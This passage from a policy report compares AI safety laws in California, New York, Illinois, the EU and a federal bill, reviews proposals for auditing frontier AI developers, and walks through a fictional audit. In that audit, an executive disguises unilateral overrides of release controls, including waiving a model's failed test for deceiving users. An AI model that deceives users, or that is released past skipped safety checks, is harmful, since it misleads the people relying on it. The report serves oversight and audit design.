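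The law doesn't require anyone independent to check whether that sentence is true. Earlier proposals would have required outside audits, but the final law left them out, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. The law prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but someone has to discover the falsehood first, and without an audit that will probably be an employee. California Legislature's *SB 53* bars developers from using contracts or policies to stop certain safety staff from reporting dangers.

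New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. That version required a yearly independent audit of each large developer's safety protocols and gave the attorney general unredacted copies of the protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final version, signed on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It does not require audits, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes its frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. The attorney general can sue over false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

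A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and enforce parts of it, according to Davis Polk, and it can write rules. The department also supervises banks, so the office should have colleagues who know how to examine a dominant official. The office's rules will determine whether it asks developers who can release a model.

The EU comes closest to making developers say who decides. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to the safety and security chapter commit to assigning responsibility for severe risks at every level of the company, including who oversees those risks, who manages them, who monitors the managers, and who gives the board assurance that the process works. One accepted way to do this is to give the monitoring job to an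 executive who isn't also in charge of research or products. Jimmy Ba, who reportedly led both research and safety at xAI, would not have fit that description.

Signatories describe this allocation in the framework they give to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The public may see only a summary. The description covers roles rather than individual decisions, so it may not show who can waive a test.

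Under the AI Act, the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance, and can obtain access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. A company that gives incorrect or misleading answers, even through negligence, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office could therefore ask who approved each release, and the company would have reason to answer carefully. But the act doesn't expressly let the office interview staff, and the evaluations it provides for are of the model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes that the act recommends outside evaluators without requiring them. Signatories to the code are expected to use them in many cases, but those evaluators would also be testing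 models.

### Laws that require someone to check

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts these disclosure rules with Illinois's new law, which adds independent verification. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers don't need a framework or a yearly audit until 1 January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement applies to developers that make the most capable models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

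The auditor's first task is to check whether the developer complied with the law's section on frameworks, which requires a company to follow its own framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming compliance with companies' own standards. A vague framework gives the auditor very little to test. If Larkfield's framework promised only that "leadership approves releases", a release approved by one executive would comply.

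The auditor's second task is more promising because it doesn't depend on what the framework promises. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the report to assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework. To judge properly whether Larkfield's head of safety has enough power, an auditor has to find out who can overrule her, which leads to the founder. A lazy auditor could instead confirm only that she exists and has a budget and a place in the relevant meetings.

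The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The law doesn't mention access to staff or systems. A list of account permissions surely counts as material, but a developer could argue that the auditor has no right to interview an engineer on the night shift or watch someone attempt a dummy release. The auditor must describe her methods and the information she reviewed, so readers should be able to tell if she interviewed no one.

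State officials will see less than the auditor. The developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days and send the state a redacted copy, and it can make the same redactions if the attorney general asks for the report. It may redact information to protect its cybersecurity. A finding that 23 people can each change a prompt alone would be useful to a hacker, so the developer could have a fairly good reason to hide the most important finding from the state.

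Illinois's ban on materially false statements about following the framework isn't limited to published documents, so it seems to cover what an executive tells the auditor. As in California, reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Mira Murati would presumably have been exempt if she had believed and repeated Sam Altman's claim about GPT-4 Turbo. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework.

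Large developers in Illinois must also give safety staff an anonymous way to report violations. Officers and directors receive the reports every quarter, except any that accuse them personally. Anthropic's policy has no such exception for complaints about its chief executive. The Illinois law covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, which may leave out an engineer who only knows how releases work. Illinois's general whistleblower law might still protect that engineer.

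The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, would require a yearly audit much like Illinois's but would give the auditor timely access to "all materials, records, personnel, systems" reasonably necessary for the job. The audits would start within a year of the bill becoming law and apply to companies that, over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee.

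The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. It would judge whether the developer's framework and governance are adequate, including for models used only internally. A verifier could therefore object to a rule that lets one person release a model, even if everyone at the company follows the rule.

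The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so executives couldn't soften the report first. Each report would have to describe any material limits on the verifier's access. The Under Secretary could read the unredacted report and order an extra assessment at any time.

The bill is weaker than Illinois's law on false statements in one respect. Its general ban covers only knowingly false or misleading statements in the report that accompanies a new model, so it isn't clear that a company would break the ban if an executive lied to the yearly auditor about who approved a release. The largest developers would also face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for a material misrepresentation or omission in their formal response to a verifier's report. The company would pay these penalties, and individuals would face prison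 only for wilfully violating an emergency order.

Those emergency orders would let the Secretary of Commerce unilaterally suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but wouldn't need the Under Secretary's agreement to issue or lift an order. Sole power to lift an order carries the same risk as sole power to restart a training run. As a check, the Secretary would have to explain in writing why the order was lifted and notify Congress within seven days.

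Anthropic circulated a separate draft bill under which only the Commerce Secretary could ask a court to halt a dangerous training run. The podcaster Rob Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general ask too, to avoid a single point of failure. He also acknowledges that Anthropic has reason to fear giving the federal government broad discretion.

Either proposal could also override the state laws. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, Illinois's audits might never begin, though federal audits would replace them.

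### Voluntary checks

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The law explicitly does not require developers to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers have a fairly weak incentive to volunteer, because an audit counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sues over harm from their model.

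The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors and, from 2029, bans unregistered people from selling certain AI audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would also have stopped them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit. Without that rule, an auditor can write a lenient report and apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends.

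Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. That seems right, since a state that later requires audits will already have rules for who can perform them.

Later in September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed an accord at a meeting with President Trump. According to NPR, they promised to monitor their systems' abilities and behaviour, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. Because either an auditor or an evaluator is enough, a developer could invite outsiders to test its models and never let anyone ask who approves a release. The accord is voluntary, so each company negotiates access with the outsider it chooses, as OpenAI has done.

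The White House has drafted a separate framework for vetting models before release. Fortune (2026) reported in August that participation would be voluntary and that the White House had no plans to publish the details, so outsiders can't tell whether the framework covers who makes decisions.

| Instrument and status | Must the developer say who decides? | Must anyone independent check? | May the examiner see records, systems and staff? | What follows a false statement? |
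|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice: enforceable since August 2026; signing the code is voluntary | Signatories allocate responsibilities and describe them to the AI Office | Outside tests of many signatories' models; no compulsory audit of governance | The AI Office can demand information and access to models; no express power to interview staff | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
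| California SB 53: in force since January 2026 | Only a general description of governance | No | No examiner | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405: signed September 2026; phased in from 2027 to 2029 | No | No; they regulate auditors whom companies choose to hire | No new right of access under SB 813 | An auditor can lose its designation or registration |
| New York RAISE Act: in force from January 2027 | Only a general description of governance | No; amendments removed the audit | Depends partly on the new office's rules | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
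| Illinois law: in force from January 2027; audits from 2028 | Only a general description of governance | Yes, every year | "Materials"; staff and systems not mentioned | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act: a bill, introduced July 2026 | Only a general description, unless later regulations require more | Yes, every year; the largest developers also need a licensed verifier | Yes, all three | Up to $1 million per day, but only for statements in certain reports |
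| White House accord: signed September 2026 | No known duty | Promised, but an evaluator of models may be enough | Whatever the company agrees to | No penalty of its own |

### Finding a power that nobody has used

A law that only requires a company to describe its governance can leave problems undiscovered that a required test might find. Suppose Larkfield publishes an accurate summary of its rule that two people must approve every change to a safeguard, but the engineer on night duty can switch off the filters by herself. The summary satisfies the law in California or New York. Nobody has to discover what the engineer can do, and Larkfield's executives can honestly say they didn't know.

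Illinois's auditor might discover it, but probably not while checking compliance, because the engineer hasn't broken any rule. She would have to treat the account as a weakness in internal controls. The law gives her a firmer basis for asking about model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Larkfield's framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers "by internal or external parties". The auditor can therefore ask which employees can copy or alter the weights, whether or not anyone has done so. No similar clause covers filters, system prompts or waived tests.

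A power that no one has used would be easiest to audit under the FRONTIER Act. An auditor with access to systems and staff could check and test the engineer's permissions, as Larkfield's auditor did for the system prompt. A verifier could then report the account as a deficiency and recommend a remedy.

Even this auditor would have to choose to check whether one person can act alone. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and an auditor could argue that these include the presumption that managers can override controls. But accountants wrote that presumption for company accounts, so a developer could argue that it doesn't apply. The federal bill offers a simple solution. The Under Secretary, who would set minimum requirements for verifiers' assessments, could require verifiers to presume that somebody senior can act alone and to test for it.

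### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under both Illinois's law and the federal bill, the developer picks its auditor and pays the fee. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law and AI, sets out the case for private verifiers before criticising it. Supporters include the scholar Gillian Hadfield, the policy writer Dean Ball and Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for the idea. They argue that officials understand AI less well than the companies do, and that fixed rules go out of date. They say private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition should push them to improve their methods. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers.

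This argument is stronger for tests of models, which change every few months, than for audits of authority. Bank examiners have long asked who can approve what, and that question stays the same when a new model comes out. Supporters could reply that tracing permissions through a developer's software still takes skilled engineers, whom governments struggle to hire. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI models, so a state agency would recruit from a very small field.

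LawAI objects that a verifier has a financial reason to please the developer that hired it. Evaluators' experience supports the worry. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and then got four, though a voluntary industry standard suggests that at least 20 are often necessary. Accenture, which Anthropic chose for embedded evaluation, also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's products. Illinois's ban on financial interests might rule out such a firm as an auditor, but the law doesn't define "financial interest".

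Supporters of verifiers can point to the FRONTIER Act's licensing rules, under which a verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But the bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Injured people would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so a merely careless verifier would have little to fear except losing its licence.

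LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer has to pay if a model causes harm, which gives it a reason to inspect the developer properly. It might be good at auditing who holds authority, since insurers that cover businesses against employee theft already ask whether two people approve payments. The main difficulty is that an insurer can't lose more than its capital, so it would have good reason to prevent a $1 billion accident but not much more reason to prevent a $1 trillion one. Insurers also have few past AI accidents to base prices on.

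Scholl thinks competition itself is the problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to judge how safe their packages of loans were. If one agency hesitated to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies were certified by the government, as AI verifiers would be, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were too small to threaten them, while an agency that refused to give a top rating would have lost business immediately.

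A regulator could stop developers from shopping around for auditors by assigning them at random. Scholl objects that this would destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers innovate. He has a point about model tests, which badly need better methods, but an audit of authority would lose little from random assignment because comparing releases with approvals takes patience and access more than invention. Illinois already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of running its law. It could add the cost of the audits to that fee and choose the auditors itself.

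The federal bill contains a cheaper, partial remedy for lenient verification. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, and a lenient verifier would be more careful if it expected a competitor to repeat its work. The bill doesn't stop the developer from using the same firm again, so the Under Secretary would need to insist on a different one.

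## Auditing a whole developer: current proposals and a worked audit

Illinois will require yearly audits of large AI developers from 2028, but its law leaves most of the method to the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to audit a whole company. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for seven years as a policy researcher and adviser. He published the proposal in January 2026 while launching AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it plans some pilot audits, but that doing audits isn't its main aim. Some of his co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain business if developers adopted the proposal.

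### Why audit the organisation as well as its models

Brundage and colleagues worry that an auditor may assess one part of a company correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole. A developer runs many models at once, so an auditor may approve the public one while staff use a riskier version internally. Someone may loosen a filter the week after the auditor tests it. A company may also protect its public product well but leave its model weights easy to steal.

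They therefore want a lead auditor to consider a company's models and software, computing hardware and governance together. Governance here includes how the company makes decisions and how clearly it assigns responsibility. Examining governance also helps the auditor judge the other evidence, because a test report deserves less trust if its writers were under pressure to launch.

The governance evidence they list includes board minutes, organisation charts, approval emails, request tickets, decision logs and earlier compliance reviews. Auditors could also interview directors, executives and the employees who run each process, sit in on meetings, and follow one decision from start to finish. This covers most of what an audit of authority needs. The main gap is software permissions, because the list mentions access controls only among the records of computing use. The list isn't meant to be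 complete, but an auditor who followed it literally might never ask whose accounts can approve a release.

### Four levels of assurance

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which express how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The last column below applies each level's description to a hidden override. The costs are the proposal's own very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Reliance on the company's statements | Could the auditor find a hidden override? |
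|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Heavy; the auditor takes most of them at face value | Only if the company's own documents reveal it |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some; conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence | Probably, if the auditor examines that decision and nobody has disguised it |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Little; the auditor checks every important claim | Usually, unless several people collude skilfully |
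| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Almost none; the auditor assumes the company will cheat if it can | Very probably, if the override left a trace |

At AAL-1, the auditor receives signed statements and an organisation chart, and interviews a few key people about reporting lines. At Larkfield, she would learn that the rules require two approvers, and the executives would confirm it. The authors concede that this wouldn't count as an audit in some other fields.

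At AAL-2, she also reads release checklists and decision records, and asks staff in several departments how decisions are made in practice. One sample conclusion is that the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". Larkfield's directors would learn from that about one decision out of 200. The auditor also assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving her. This is risky in an audit of authority, because an executive who overrides a control may be deceiving everyone else at an otherwise honest company.

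An AAL-3 auditor can examine any decision, interview anyone relevant and read internal messages about safety. The auditor reviews major decisions as they happen, including safety exceptions. Someone other than the company pays the auditor.

AAL-4 adds tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and several independently chosen audit teams. Its intended uses include verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China. But if two approvers signed because they were afraid to refuse, even a record that nobody can alter would show two genuine signatures. AAL-4 therefore protects much better against forged approvals than against approvals given out of deference.

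The paper's summary says that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, technically or organisationally. A later passage calls AAL-3 at least "very difficult" and AAL-4 "infeasible". In January 2026, the paper estimated that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027, if enough investment came soon. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading ones.

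Much of the difficulty at the higher levels is technical. An auditor would need to prove that a company hadn't trained a secret model, for example by accounting for all its computing. That wouldn't help her find a waived test, since skipping a test uses no computing. To find one, she needs the right to read approvers' messages and interview them privately, which a developer could grant now. An audit of authority could therefore have much of AAL-3's access to people and records well before the technical tools are ready. The paper that proposes these levels suggests that early pilots of AAL-3 try procedural methods that already exist.

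### Internal audit

Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance by itself. But an internal team can watch decisions all year, while most outside auditors are there only part of the time.

In *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) made one of the first detailed cases for internal audit teams at AI developers. In a survey he cites, 86% of 51 experts agreed that developers aiming for human-level AI should have such a team. He found no public sign that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic had one, although the big listed technology companies seemed to. Internal audit was also missing from most of the frameworks that researchers later scored.

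Schuett's main argument is that internal audit would keep directors better informed. Most directors work part time and depend on executives for information, and the executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer can tell the board how large the risks are, and a head of internal audit can tell it how reliable that assessment is. At OpenAI, the directors learned of the GPT-4 test in India by chance, and an internal auditor with access to release records might have told them sooner. But in a revised version of the paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett writes that it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed in the dispute between Altman and the board. He also acknowledges that the evidence for internal audit comes from other industries and may not apply to AI.

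He suggests starting with a head of audit and two staff, and growing to between three and five staff over two years. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, work out what such a team would examine. They divide its work into three layers:

- Model audits check whether tests of dangerous abilities are accurate and whether safeguards work.
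- System audits cover access controls, logging, monitoring and the response to incidents.
- Governance audits cover board oversight, the routes by which staff raise concerns, release gates (the approvals a model needs before it can go ahead) and override controls.

Governance audits are the cheapest, and their findings stay accurate longest because decision rights change slowly. But a company with good rules can still have bad software. For example, the credit-reporting company Equifax had policies for handling security incidents but failed to fix a known weakness before hackers used it in 2017.

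An audit of who can act alone needs to cover both the governance layer and the system layer, because a release gate is both a written rule and a setting in the release software. Technical information is therefore essential to this kind of audit, although Gomez and colleagues consider it less critical for governance audits. At Larkfield, 23 people could each change the chatbot's prompt alone, and an auditor who read only the policy and the minutes would not have found any of them.

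They compare three staffing arrangements. Using employees keeps sensitive information inside the company, but outsiders may doubt the audit's independence. An outside firm looks more independent, but it may also sell the company other services, and the company has to share sensitive data with it. They prefer the third arrangement, a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists. A company can also change its approach as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

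They treat one audit a year as the baseline for high-risk areas, with more frequent audits after serious incidents. If a model is released without the required safety approvals, the team could complete an unscheduled review in six to eight weeks. That is slow for a model already in use, so software that continuously checks running models against approvals should flag the problem first.

The team would need organisation charts, written procedures, interviews, incident records and technical logs. Without interviews and incident records, according to the paper, auditors can assess only whether a control is well designed, not whether people follow it.

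### Who internal auditors answer to

One obvious objection to internal audit is that the auditors work for the people they examine. Schuett accepts that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors. An executive who can't order an auditor to drop a finding may still be able to cut the auditor's budget or leave her out of meetings. An auditor who owns shares in the company also gains from a successful launch. An engineer who moves into internal audit may end up checking controls he built, so Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period.

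Schuett's remedy is to have the head of audit report directly to the board, preferably to its audit committee. She also informs executives of her findings, but they can't interfere with her work. If someone refuses her access to documents or meetings, she tells the directors, who can take it up with management. She must also tell the directors if executives accept a risk she considers unacceptable and won't reconsider.

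At Barings, the internal auditors warned senior managers that Nick Leeson ran both trading and settlement, and the managers left him in charge of both. If the auditors had been required to report that inaction to the directors, somebody else would have had a chance to intervene. It would also help if directors from outside management set the head of audit's pay and had to approve any decision to dismiss them.

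The reporting line is much less useful if the founder chairs the board or can replace its members, because the auditors then report to the person they most need to examine. Schuett sees outside audits as a necessary complement to internal ones and wants outsiders to review the internal team every two or three years. The internal team could sensibly watch permissions and exceptions throughout the year, while an outside auditor examines the founder and the board and checks whether earlier findings led to changes.

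### A worked audit of Larkfield

Larkfield is fictional, and the audit below is original to this report. It combines methods from the proposals above with methods from banking and financial auditing.

Larkfield's directors hire an outside auditor and two assistants for ten weeks, beginning in January. Between them they work about 150 days, compared with 100 for the largest audits in Gomez and colleagues' sample plan. The auditor can export data herself, interview anyone alone and read approvers' messages from the week before any decision she questions. This is roughly AAL-2, plus the access to messages from AAL-3.

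Three of the previous year's 200 logged decisions were overrides by Larkfield's product chief, who has made them all look normal. This makes them harder to spot than in the earlier sampling example.

| Decision | What happened | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| March release | The product chief approved it twice, the second time from the account of a colleague who had left | Two approvals |
| June waiver | A model failed a test for deceiving users. The product chief had the result marked "not applicable", and a deputy added the second approval | Two approvals |
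| October restart | The product chief restarted a halted training run. An assistant entered the head of safety's approval "by phone", though the head of safety had never given it | Two approvals |

An auditor could read all 200 entries and find nothing wrong.

### Listing decisions from their outcomes

Before reading the log, the auditor uses the company's systems to build her own list of models in use, filter changes, halts, restarts and required tests with no valid result. She also compares each running model's digital fingerprint with that of the version Larkfield tested, in case somebody swapped the model.

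She finds 203 events, of which 200 match the log. Two of the other three are automatic restarts after power cuts. The third involves a model that 12 researchers have used since May without recorded approval.

The March release and the October restart both match entries with two approvals, so neither is suspicious yet. The June waiver is suspicious because the log describes a test as not applicable, but the testing system still holds a failed result for it. She can't tell from this who made the decision.

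Her list would omit any model running on a partner's computers. It would also omit decisions to ignore a warning, so she asks for every serious alert and what happened after each one.

### Reading the rules

Next she reads the policy, the written delegations and the organisation chart for each month of the year. Neither approver is allowed to report to the other, so she checks each pair of names against the chart in force on the day they approved.

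In June, the second approver was the product chief's deputy, so the waiver broke the rule, whatever the deputy thought of it. The deputy moved to another department in September, so the two approvals would have looked independent on the current chart.

She also finds that the policy doesn't specify whether an approver can agree by phone. The October entry is therefore harder to judge, but not yet suspicious. The March entry still looks fine, since the policy allowed both people named in it to approve releases.

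These documents could not show her whether an approver felt free to refuse. They mention the founder only as a director, with no part in releases.

### Extracting permissions

The auditor exports a list of every account that can approve a decision, as she did for the chatbot's prompt. She compares the 31 accounts with the personnel department's employee list and finds that one belongs to someone who left in January of the previous year. That account approved a single release, in March. The log-in records show that both approvals for that release came from the product chief's laptop, four minutes apart.

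This is strong evidence against the product chief, though somebody else could have used the laptop. She keeps a copy of the records before asking anyone about them.

The permissions also show that six assistants can enter approvals on behalf of other people. They did so 11 times during the year, including for the October restart. She also finds that the night engineer can switch off the filters, although nobody has used that power. The founder has no account on the system, so no list of permissions could reveal the founder's influence.

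### Tracing the exceptions

She checks each unusual entry with the person who supposedly agreed to it. For the 11 approvals that assistants entered, she asks each approver in writing what they decided and when, without telling them what the log shows. Ten of the replies match the approvers' messages from that week. The head of safety replies that the October run had restarted before anyone mentioned it.

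The account that changed the June test result belongs to a test engineer, and the computing records show that a research manager started the unlogged model. The auditor cannot tell from either fact who gave the instruction.

She also looks for releases that went ahead despite a recorded safety objection, a check that Gomez and colleagues suggest. She finds none, but a cautious employee may have raised an objection only in conversation. She could also miss an exception that nobody labelled as one, such as a test that staff shortened until the model passed.

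### Interviewing people separately

The auditor uses the release system's records to pick 22 of the 60 people who work on releases, and adds four former employees whom Larkfield has allowed to talk to her. She interviews each person alone, and talks to the test engineer and the deputy on the same morning so they can't easily compare notes.

The test engineer says the product chief phoned and asked for the result to be marked "not applicable". The deputy says the product chief called the waiver a formality, and admits signing without opening the test results. The research manager says the product chief called the unlogged model "just a trial" that didn't need an entry. The assistant remembers being told in October that the head of safety had agreed.

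The four accounts describe different events, but all point to the same person. They also fit the records, which matters because the four employees could share a grudge against that person.

Two approvers tell the auditor that, before a launch in August, the founder gave them the date while tests were still running, and both felt that refusing would have been pointless. In the log, that launch is among the 197 decisions that followed the rules. She can't prove that either approver would otherwise have refused, so she reports it as a sign of deference, not an override. If both had been too frightened to tell her, she would have had no reason to question the launch.

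### Watching a test

She now knows how the product chief acted alone, but not whether anyone else could. With the directors' permission, she watches staff make six attempts to act alone, using dummy models.

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| One approval | Refused |
| Two proper approvals | Accepted |
| Two approvals from one person with two accounts | Accepted |
| Approvals from a manager and the manager's deputy | Accepted |
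| A second approval entered by an assistant | Accepted, with no notice to the supposed approver |
| Internal use of a model with no log entry | Nobody noticed in ten working days |

For the last attempt, she borrows a method from Schuett, who suggests asking an engineer to break a policy to see whether anyone catches it.

The software counts accounts instead of people and has no record of who reports to whom, so the product chief and others can still disguise an override in any of the three ways. Larkfield closed the former employee's account as soon as the auditor asked about it, but that solved very little.

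These attempts can't prove who acted in March, June or October. They also don't test whether an approver would refuse the founder. She considers staging a request from the founder, but the founder would have to know about the test and would probably ask more politely than usual.

### Reporting to the directors

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give the full report to the board and relevant executives, after letting the company correct factual mistakes. At Larkfield, the report is about one of those executives, the product chief. The auditor therefore gives her evidence to the directors who are not in management before she shows the product chief a draft.

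The product chief replies that the deception test was designed for public products and didn't apply to a model for internal use. This view may be sincere and even correct. The auditor includes it in the report but doesn't change the finding, because the rule required somebody independent to agree.

The auditor uses the format of Gomez and colleagues' sample finding, which includes a risk rating, the likely impact, a recommendation, management's response and a named person responsible for the fix. She recommends that the software identify people instead of accounts, block approvals by anyone who reports to the other approver, and stop assistants from approving for others. She makes the head of infrastructure responsible for the fix instead of the product chief, who had bypassed the control. She also asks to repeat the six attempts after the deadline.

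### Wording the finding

"Larkfield's release controls are effective" would be a poor conclusion even if she had found no overrides. It doesn't tell readers which controls she tested, or when. "Nobody can release a model alone" would be worse, because no audit could establish it. A useful finding separates what the auditor tested from what she took on trust. Larkfield's could read:

> Last year one executive put four safety-relevant decisions into effect without independent agreement: a release in March, the internal use of an unlogged model from May, a waived test in June and a restart in October. On 2 March this year, the approval software still allowed one person to do this in three ways. We compared the log with records from Larkfield's own computers, checked who held every approving account, questioned approvers directly, interviewed 26 people individually and observed six attempts with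 dummy models. We found no other overrides. We took on trust that the computer records were complete, that no model ran on outside computers, and that people told us the truth about phone calls. We did not test whether approvers would refuse the founder. Our findings about last year do not expire, but those about the software expire on 2 September, or earlier if Larkfield changes the approval software, the list of approvers or their reporting lines.

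The sentence "We found no other overrides" is weaker than "There were no other overrides", and the paragraph after it explains why. If Larkfield had refused to let her see some of the messages, the finding would need to mention that too. Brundage and colleagues argue that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, which means assuming the missing evidence would have counted against the company.

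They also want findings to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. They suggest examining governance once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring the fastest-changing settings continuously. A single expiry date for the whole Larkfield report would therefore be misleading, because the finding about what the product chief did in October will stay true, while an administrator could make the list of approving accounts out of date in a minute.

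If Larkfield publishes a summary for its customers, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor confirm that it is fair. The summary should also keep the expiry terms. If Larkfield replaces its approval software in April, it should stop citing the March test results on the day of the change, even though their printed expiry date is months away.
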